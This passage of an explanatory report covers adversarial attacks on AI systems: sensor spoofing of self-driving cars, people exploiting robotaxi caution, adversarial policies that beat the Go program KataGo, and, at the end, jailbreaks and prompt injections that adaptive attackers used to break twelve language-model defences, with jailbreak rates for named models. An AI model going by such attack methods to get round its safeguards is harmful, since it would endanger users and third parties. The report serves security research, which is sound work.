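Sato and colleagues then tested a complete research vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware. It normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car at 5 km/h. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h and stopped for a wall that didn't exist, though a person standing in the road could also have made it stop. The whole system failed in both tests, but at speeds far below 60 km/h and on a platform that used lidar to detect obstacles. A production car that combines lidar with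 cameras or radar might not have failed in the same way.

Other researchers have used mirrors instead of lasers. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) combined outdoor sensor measurements with tests on Autoware, but produced dangerous driving only in simulation. In the closed-loop tests of *MirrorGuard* (2026), where the vehicle's movements change what its sensors measure next, phantom reflections made the vehicle stop. A filter removed more than 98% of the phantom measurements, and in the setting examined most closely, the few that remained did not form an object. The filter released about 95% of an ordinary scan immediately, so it added little delay.

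A car can also use lidar to work out where it is, by matching its surroundings to a stored map. In road experiments, the *SLAMSpoof* attack (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, in three popular matching programs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where there are many features to match, and presents a version that works better there. It also proposes a defence that checks the position against the vehicle's motion sensors, much as an airliner can check GPS against an inertial unit.

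Combining different sensors should help for the same reason, but an attacker might deceive two at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) placed matching false objects in camera and lidar data and succeeded in 85.5% of 400 attempts. They altered the data directly and tested only the perception model. Their result is good evidence that two sensors can agree on an object that isn't there, but much weaker evidence that someone beside a road could make them agree.

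Simulation can also make a brief false object look more dangerous than it is. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested false camera objects at simulated speeds of 20 to 50 mph, and most took effect only when the car was within about 10 metres. At 50 mph, the car had 0.18 seconds between detecting the object and reaching it. The paper treats this as forcing emergency braking and risking a rear-end collision, but even hard braking would slow the car by only about 3 mph in that time. The danger depends on whether the car keeps braking after the object has gone, which varies with the software.

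### From a misread sign to a crash

A misread sign causes a crash only if several other things go wrong. The car has to act on the mistake, or its driver has to rely on the display. The driver, the map and the other sensors must all fail to correct it, and somebody has to be in the way. In symbols, with each probability conditional on everything before it,

P(crash) = P(altered sign) × P(misread) × P(wrong action) × P(no correction) × P(collision).

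Most sign studies measure only the second factor. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes similar chains of events for lidar. Hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensor data and the attack continues with little interruption while the car is close to the object. An attack with a 96% success rate against a detector may therefore have a much lower chance of causing a crash.

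To attribute a real crash to an altered sign, investigators would need the sign itself, or photographs taken before anyone replaced it. They would also need the car's recorded images and software logs to show that the car misread the sign and that the mistake changed its speed or direction. They would then have to repeat the approach with a clean sign and find that the car behaved differently. *MirrorGuard* provides similar evidence on a small scale. With the board in one position, all 88 stop messages named a phantom object, and when the researchers left the board there but turned off its reflection, the vehicle no longer stopped. However, the car behind it followed a standard model of driver behaviour with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds, so any estimate of a rear-end collision depends on how well that model matches real drivers.

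No public investigation appears to have attributed a road crash to an altered sign or to deliberately falsified lidar or camera data. The AI Incident Database includes the 2017 sticker study, but that was a laboratory result. One likely reason is that vandals have easier options. Stealing a stop sign endangers everyone at the junction and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Investigators might also miss such an attack. A sticker that affects only software may look like graffiti to a police officer, and if the car stores no images from its sign-reading camera, investigators would have nothing to compare the sticker with.

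## Driverless taxis and people who exploit their caution

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, avoid crashes partly by stopping when something is in the way. This works extremely well on ordinary streets, but it also gives protesters, pranksters and attackers a dependable way to hold a car still. They don't need to deceive its sensors, because the car will stop for anyone who stands in front of it.

### Waymo's crash record

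By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with the number it would expect from average human drivers in the same places. The counts below include crashes that were someone else's fault, and some are approximate because Waymo rounds its figures.

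| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 79 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

There were only three serious crashes, so allowing for chance in that count alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The reported reduction was 91% in late 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, and 92% in an earlier 2026 update from Waymo. The rise to 95% may be chance, but even an 85% reduction would be very large.

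Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, since denser districts have more crashes. For the any-injury category, it adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately with those involving human drivers. However, its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

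### Who checked the figures

Waymo produced the comparison itself, using crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator. Its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, where *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the first 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Including doubtful cases, driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. For injury crashes,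 the reduction was 81%.

The two comparisons show nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, although their counting methods differ greatly. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, which makes no allowance for unreported crashes, is 1.49. The IIHS comparison also has a lower rate for Waymo, 0.28 instead of 0.67, because the researchers discarded minor incidents. Such different methods are unlikely to give the same reduction by chance.

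Both comparisons depend on mileage figures that no federal rule requires Waymo to publish, though Waymo would have had to overstate them about fivefold to show an 81% reduction if its cars crashed as often as human drivers. The IIHS study's limited coverage is a stronger reason for caution, since it includes less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's latest comparison. Its results also varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, although the Austin figure comes from only two crashes. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt.

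### Cones and eggs

Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touches the Waymo vehicle. If two other drivers collide while trying to get around a stopped robotaxi, the crash doesn't count, and neither does a blocked ambulance or a passenger who misses a flight. Someone who stops a robotaxi can therefore cause real harm that doesn't appear in the crash record.

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video of people disabling empty robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. California regulators were about to vote on letting Waymo and Cruise run paid services around the clock in San Francisco. The activists complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The city's fire chief had similar complaints, and her department had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis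 since May 2022.

The cars treat the cone as an obstacle in traffic, according to Futurism's *End of the Road*. They are designed to stop for obstacles, though presumably not to wait indefinitely for an object on their own bonnet. A human driver would get out and remove the cone. Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little impact on its fleet but risked causing congestion. Waymo did not comment in time for the article.

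Cones have since been used to harass driverless taxis. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that a man has thrown eggs at Waymos about 30 times since the service opened in Denver in September 2026. According to a police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stops his car in front of a taxi and places cones around the taxi so that it can't leave. Again, the designers intended the taxi to refuse to drive through cones.

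Waymo took the cars out of service for cleaning, at a total cost of about $2,000, and reported no permanent damage. Prosecutors declined to bring charges. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a Waymo spokesman who calls vandalism "unacceptable" and says the company works with local police. The harm is small, but one man produced about 30 encounters in three months, and a test fleet could have driven around Denver for years without meeting anyone who behaved like him.

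### Passengers in a car that won't move

Late one night in May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district while Sherman Watson was sitting in the front passenger seat. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that for about ten minutes Watson couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. The attackers shattered the windscreen, and Watson thought his life was in danger. In January, a man had attacked another stationary robotaxi for six minutes with a passenger trapped inside.

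Police classified the attack on Watson's car as "malicious mischief". Waymo refused to give him the car's video, saying he had no proper legal justification to request it. The police could seek a warrant for the video only if Waymo wanted to press charges. Barmann argues that Waymo has done little to address the danger to passengers.

A driverless taxi should not drive at people, even if they are vandals. But a human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or edged away once the attack was clear. Waymo's remote staff, who can help a car interpret unusual surroundings, could in principle recognise an attack through the cameras and help the car find a way out.

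Letting anyone override the car's caution would be riskier. A malicious passenger could claim to be under attack to make the car push through a crowd, and a remote worker might misread a confused scene. A horn button and a quick connection to someone who can call the police would avoid most of that risk, though neither would get the car moving.

These attacks seem to be rare, since Waymo has provided millions of rides in San Francisco. But press reports include only the cases that passengers make public, and Waymo's crash comparison, which shows a 95% reduction in serious crashes, does not count assaults. It also leaves out assaults by or against human taxi drivers, which a driverless car rules out. It is therefore still unclear whether a passenger is safer from violence in a Waymo than in an ordinary taxi.

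### Fifty bookings on one street

The engineer Riley Walz exploited a different behavior, which is that the taxis come when people order them. In July 2025, he and about 50 other people gathered on a long dead-end street in San Francisco, and each ordered a Waymo but didn't get in. Walz called it a "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests. He made the prank public that October, according to SFist (2025), and it returned to the news in August 2026.

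Each car came when someone ordered it, waited, and left when nobody appeared, as a taxi should. By Walz's account in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo charged each customer a $5 no-show fee. Three or four human drivers came along, laughed and drove around the queue. Waymo eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning. Walz thought the company had handled it well and compared the demand to that at the end of a big concert.

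In *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, Hong (2026) presents the prank as evidence that robotaxis need better cybersecurity. That is only partly right, because nobody broke into anything. Every booking appeared genuine in Waymo's software, so stronger encryption wouldn't have stopped the prank, but a limit on how many cars Waymo sends to one street at a time might have. Waymo and California's motor vehicle department did not respond to Hong's requests for comment.

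The harm was minor and local, but the no-show fees totaled only about $250, which would hardly deter someone who wanted to block the road to a hospital. Waymo responded by switching off rides in the area, which also denied service to real customers there. This was probably still the right choice, because the alternative was to keep sending cars into a queue.

### The crosswalk game

Protesters and vandals are a small minority. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked what ordinary pedestrians would do once they knew that a car would always stop. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats a crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but would rather give way than collide.

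Let b be the benefit to a pedestrian of crossing now instead of waiting, p the chance of being hit and L the loss from being hit. A pedestrian who cares only about these will cross when

b > pL.

Suppose a pedestrian gains 5 by crossing in front of a car and loses 1,000 if it hits them. If drivers are sometimes drunk or distracted and the chance of being hit is 0.01, the expected loss is 10, so the pedestrian waits. If a careful self-driving car lowers that chance to 0.00001, the expected loss is 0.01, so the pedestrian steps out and the car's passengers wait instead. According to UC Santa Cruz, pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model likewise yield to a human driver but assert their right to cross in front of a self-driving car.

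Pedestrians can exploit a driverless car because they know in advance that it will give way. Its manufacturer can't easily pretend otherwise. Maclean's points out that hitting a pedestrian would create enormous legal problems for the industry, so manufacturers have a strong reason to make their cars stop. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving among "unaccompanied five-year-old children". He thought the delays might slow the adoption of self-driving cars. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving busy streets over to people on foot.

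The inequality predicts that pedestrians will behave differently only where the risk, p, crosses the threshold b/L, which is 0.005 with these numbers. If human drivers at a quiet crossing already give way so reliably that p is 0.001, pedestrians will already step out in front of them, and a driverless car won't change that. The largest change should come on streets where pedestrians now wait because they don't trust drivers to give way.

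Many pedestrians also give way from habit or courtesy, even when they are in no danger. A cost c for feeling rude, or for breaking a habit, changes the condition to

b > pL + c.

If c is 6 in the example, the pedestrian waits even when p is zero. But c could fall as driverless cars become familiar, because people may feel less courtesy towards a car with nobody in it and habits can fade. Pedestrians also need time to learn to recognise driverless cars and trust them to stop. The model shows how people would eventually behave if they cared only about time and injury, but not how quickly their behaviour would change.

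### What pedestrians have done so far

Waymo's crash data show that pedestrians are not yet exploiting its cars in ways that get many pedestrians hurt. But the low count, seven injuries where the benchmark predicts 93, could mean either that people rarely step in front of the cars or that they often do and the cars stop. The game predicts that they often do. A proper test would be to count how often pedestrians force a car to brake, per mile and on the same streets, over several years. Waymo's crash comparison doesn't include that count.

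Rear-end crashes are indirect evidence, since a car that often brakes for pedestrians might surprise the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, with an uncertainty range from 65% less often to 3% more often. In Waymo's larger dataset, injuries in front-to-rear crashes are 48% below the benchmark, compared with 96% below at intersections. Frequent braking could explain part of that gap, but a simpler explanation is that even a very good driver can do little about someone approaching too fast from behind.

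The present crash record leaves a wide margin if pedestrians do become bolder. If every pedestrian injury came from someone stepping out, and the cars remained equally good at stopping, people would have to step out about 13 times as often before Waymo's pedestrian injury rate matched the human benchmark. But bolder pedestrians may also step out later, when the car is closer. At 30 mph, a car braking hard needs about 13 metres to stop even with no reaction time, so anyone who trusts it to stop within 5 metres is mistaken.

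The best street evidence so far for Millard-Ball's prediction involves delay rather than injury. In a letter quoted by Barmann, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that Waymos "struggled to navigate growing volumes of vehicular traffic and pedestrians" in the city on 4 July 2026. By the end of the fireworks they had stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets. A car that gives way to every pedestrian can't get through a steady stream of them, even if nobody plans to block it, although heavy traffic alone might have caused much of the trouble. Waymos had also caused gridlock during a power cut the previous December, when they couldn't get through intersections without working signals.

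Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of San Francisco's biggest events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl, and that it would keep working with city agencies. Lurie wants the company to share more operational information and to "prove it before you deploy it". Crash rates can't provide that proof, so Waymo would need to report how often its cars get stuck, for how long and whom they block, and to test them among people who know the cars will stop.

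## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

Researchers have found weaknesses in programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. Nobody designed these weaknesses into the programs, whereas pedestrians can exploit a driverless taxi because its designers chose to make it give way. The researchers could also measure the weaknesses more precisely than anyone has on a road, because a lost game harms nobody and a computer can play thousands of games.

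In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it. Professionals and enthusiasts practise against it and use it to analyse their games.

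### How KataGo learns and searches

KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and gives two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. At each position x where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

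Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the continuations examined so far after c, π(c) is the probability the network assigns to c, and S is the number of positions examined so far. The first term is larger for moves that have looked good, and the second is larger for moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly explored. The constant α sets the balance between them. Each pass through the tree is called a visit, and after a set number of visits KataGo tends to play the move it has explored most.

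KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the choices the search made, and its estimates of winning closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples. By mid-2022 KataGo had trained on about 57 million games.

### Why its strength seemed settled

Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and beyond about 128 visits per move it is superhuman. At 512 visits, its estimated Elo rating is over 600 points above the best human player's. A gap of d Elo points means the stronger player should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games, or about 97% for a gap of 600.

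That rating comes from a chain of comparisons. Another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. An early KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and later versions beat earlier ones. The chain relies on the assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C. This assumption works well for ordinary opponents but fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock.

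There was also a theoretical reason for confidence. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy wins at least half its games against any opponent, provided the players take each colour equally often. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on such a strategy. KataGo's training only approximates them, but unlike most software, KataGo did face an opponent at every move in training. However, that opponent was not looking for KataGo's particular blind spots. A copy of KataGo misjudges the same positions, so it seldom exploits the resulting mistakes.

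Go is too large for anyone to calculate KataGo's worst-case result over all possible opponents, so researchers can only look for an opponent that it plays badly against.

### An opponent trained against one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to make a particular opponent fail. During a game, theirs could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could also query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights, and KataGo stayed fixed during the attack.

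The attacking network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with no knowledge of the game. It learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions.

The first successful attacker exploited the way computers score Go. A game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are "dead", or unable to avoid capture, and remove them. KataGo was using the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board. The attacker left some hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

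Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and versions of the Tromp-Taylor rules were the most common ones in its training. Both facts count against the objection, raised by some Go players, that KataGo had really won these games and had passed because it was playing as a human would. KataGo's own predictions also count against it. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. If KataGo had evaluated the position correctly under the rules and passed only to follow human convention, it would not have predicted a win.

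The critics would have had a stronger case if they had argued that the result was weak evidence about KataGo in normal use. The attack stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move, which is still below the superhuman level. With a simple patch that stopped it from passing too early, KataGo also won all 1,000 games against this attacker. But the patch introduced a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to steer the patched program into these positions.

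### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. It wins by capturing stones, so its victories don't depend on the scoring rules. The attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker surrounds the ring. A human player would see the danger and escape in time. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

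Wang and colleagues' attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, unpatched KataGo playing at 4,096 visits, which is well into the superhuman range. A perfect player in KataGo's place would have won at least half. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power that they estimated was used to train KataGo, and a version trained with about half that amount was already winning 94% of its games against the patched KataGo.

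More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it had ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. With so few games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The researchers also took five positions from lost games in which KataGo could still have won and gave it a billion visits to find the right move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

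Search is a weak remedy because it relies on the same network to decide which continuations to explore and how good they are. It corrects the misjudgement only if it goes deep enough to reach the capture. The attacker also changed its play when trained against deeper search. The capture came about six moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and about eight moves after it when KataGo used ten million.

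### An attacker that loses to beginners

The same attacker loses to human amateurs. A member of the research team who was a Go novice beat it, and in over 2,300 games on the online Go server KGS it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage there because its search predicted each human's replies as if the human were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the attacker also did poorly against other versions of KataGo.

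The attacker's losses to amateurs show that training it with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo did not simply make it a better Go player. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo. Elo ratings rank players in a single order and cannot represent this cycle, so KataGo's rating could not have predicted its losses to the attacker.

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against a second program, Leela Zero, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage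 that would let a human professional beat any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

Pelrine exploited the weakness without access to the bot's network and with far fewer than a million practice games. Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, but once people understood it, they could exploit it by hand. KataGo had been in public use for about three years, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Most people who play KataGo are trying to play good Go, which is unlikely to expose it.

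### Three defences

Wu responded by having 0.08% of KataGo's training games, from December 2022 onward, begin from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

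In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024; AAAI 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The percentages in the table's middle columns are the attacker's win rates. The last column gives the total computing power used to train the new attacker, including any earlier version it started from, as a share of the power used to train the program under attack.

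| Defence | Earlier attacker | New attacker | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Constructed positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Repeated adversarial training | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

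All the new attackers in the table use rings. The researchers also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The "gift" attacker, trained with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search.

Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new ring attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from a 91% win rate, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older ring attacker to the updated program. This took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 GPU, or about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, compared with the 9% in the table for training an attacker from scratch.

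In repeated adversarial training, the program trains until it consistently beats the current attacker, then the attacker trains against the updated program, and the cycle starts again. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of this. The program played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final program could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but not the one trained against it afterwards. It had also become somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and the 2022 KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits.

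Two further attackers, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games against the final program at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made some attacks harder, and it largely protects users who can run deep searches from those attackers.

The attackers in all nine rounds used rings, which differed in the size and shape of the stones inside. A person who had learned to avoid one ring would almost certainly avoid them all, but the program seems to have learned each variation more or less separately.

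The researchers trained a vision transformer from scratch to test one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's usual network is convolutional, so it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that it learned a local method for judging whether stones are safe, which fails for large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Theirs reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

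The transformer still lost to ring attacks. The attack behind the 467% in the table took a lot of compute, since the attacker had inherited 2,223 GPU-days of training from the original attacker, while the transformer had received only 563. The original attacker also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without any adaptation, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. A reader who had suspected convolutions commented "looks like I was wrong" on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary on the Alignment Forum.

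The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where no two points are very far apart. During training, it became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it became stronger at ordinary Go. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, as might methods developed for poker and the board game Stratego. Neither study tested these approaches on Go.

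### Each known attack was easy to stop

Most encouragingly, the program could learn to resist any particular attacker with little computation. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". Over the nine rounds, training the program took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, even though attacking takes far more resources than defending. This is because a defender who waits for an attack can fix the weakness easily, but only after losing some games. To fix it beforehand, the defender must also search for it, without knowing how many others remain. Waiting is a good policy for a Go program, because Wu can study the lost games and add them to the training, but it would be a poor one for a system whose first failure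 kills someone.

If the final program had been tested only against its earlier attackers, it would have won almost every game with a moderate amount of search, but that result would not have helped predict how well the next attacker would do.

A larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually leave few new ones to find, and Tseng and colleagues recommend developing more efficient ways to generate them. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which doesn't need to train an opponent to search for situations where a program does badly. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defending program update while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

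### Newer versions of KataGo

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks that month, but the researchers left them out because running them would have required extra engineering. They also cite another team's work on a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. That network was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

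People still use KataGo as a standard of strong play. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, uses KataGo version 1.18.2 as an opponent. This version has the same network design as the 2023 and 2024 versions that lost to ring attacks. The benchmark's agents start from favourable positions and make at most eight moves per game, whereas Pelrine's published wins took around 200 moves, so the results provide no information about ring attacks.

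A stronger version of KataGo is not necessarily less vulnerable. The May 2024 network was slightly stronger than the December 2023 one at ordinary Go, yet its new attacker won more often. The 2022 win rate of 97% is also not a reliable estimate for a current version, since KataGo's developers have had years to add ring positions to its training.

### From Go to other systems

The case for generalising from Go is that it should have been one of the easiest domains in which to build a robust program. KataGo was far better than any human, a lead that most AI systems people rely on do not have in their own fields. An attacker can only choose among legal moves, and a program can in principle beat both weak and clever opponents. After 2022 the defenders also knew what kind of attack to expect and could generate as many examples as their computing power allowed. If strength and a few obvious countermeasures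 were not enough under these conditions, there is little reason to expect them to suffice elsewhere.

The experiments also gave the attacker unusual advantages. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker played about a million games and queried its network freely. A bank or an online service can limit the number of attempts, change its system without notice and close suspicious accounts. These measures would have slowed the training considerably, but they would not have stopped Pelrine, who learned from games against one program and beat a bot he had never trained against. An attack does not always transfer to other systems, though. The stickers, for example, failed against most production cars.

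All the programs in these tests also learned in similar ways, so the ring weakness could be specific to that training method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They cite a separate team whose trained opponent won 65% of games against a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows, at 800 visits. This confirms their result, but only for a similar kind of system. Earlier adversarial policies had beaten simulated robots in physical contests, which are quite unlike Go, but those robots performed below human level and might have lost because they were not very good.

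The Go results are strong evidence that high average performance doesn't prove robustness. They are much weaker evidence about how often other systems have weaknesses this easy to find, and they can't be used to estimate how often attacks on a self-driving car or a trading program would succeed.

The ring attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11 points. KataGo's developer considers Go on an 8-by-8 board tentatively solved, so the program's play at that size is close to perfect and leaves an attacker very little to exploit. Tseng and colleagues chose not to study such small boards because they don't expect AI systems to come that close to perfection at complex real-world tasks.

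## Language models tested against attackers who adapt

Someone attacking a language model can write anything, whereas a Go player is limited to legal moves. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse for safety reasons, such as helping with a crime. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Jailbreaks mostly endanger people other than the user, while prompt injections endanger the user, particularly when the model is an agent that can open files, send messages or spend money.

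Developers often test language models with a static set of attacks that worked on earlier models. This takes few resources, and every model is tested on the same attacks.

### Twelve defences, tested twice

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 existing defences against adaptive attackers. The designers of most had reported attack success rates close to zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack that seemed most likely to work, adapted it using the target's responses and ran it with plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

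| How the defence works | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | 3 | Over 95% against all three |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters what goes into or comes out of the model | 4 | Over 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Runs a hidden check for hijacking | 2 | 95% against one, every case against the other |

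Three of the defences have results for both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark. The two prompt-based defences let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks, and the training-based one let through 2%. At least 95% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against each of the three. As in Go, training against known attacks stopped those attacks but few others.

One of the hidden checks depends on the attacker not knowing how it works. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it, so secrecy helped a little. One filter did best, holding the success rate to 71%, but filters flag more harmless text than the other defences do. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

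People did even better than the automated attacks. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, they succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while automated search succeeded in 69%. A scenario counted as a success if even one participant managed it, so the 100% success rate is a good estimate of what a determined community can do, but not of what a single attacker can do.

The researchers deliberately ignored the cost of an attack because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence does not provide real security if it can be broken with a day's work on rented computers. That is the right standard for a defence whose designers call it robust, but a company deciding whether to release a product also needs to know who would be willing to do that work.

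### Fixed disguises and adaptive searches

Most of those defences were research prototypes or separate filters, so a complete commercial model might resist attacks better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. The June 2026 version covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A revised version adds Fable 5.1 and counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, from five companies, rate the reply as harmful. The original panel had three judges, one of which approved almost every reply.

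| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

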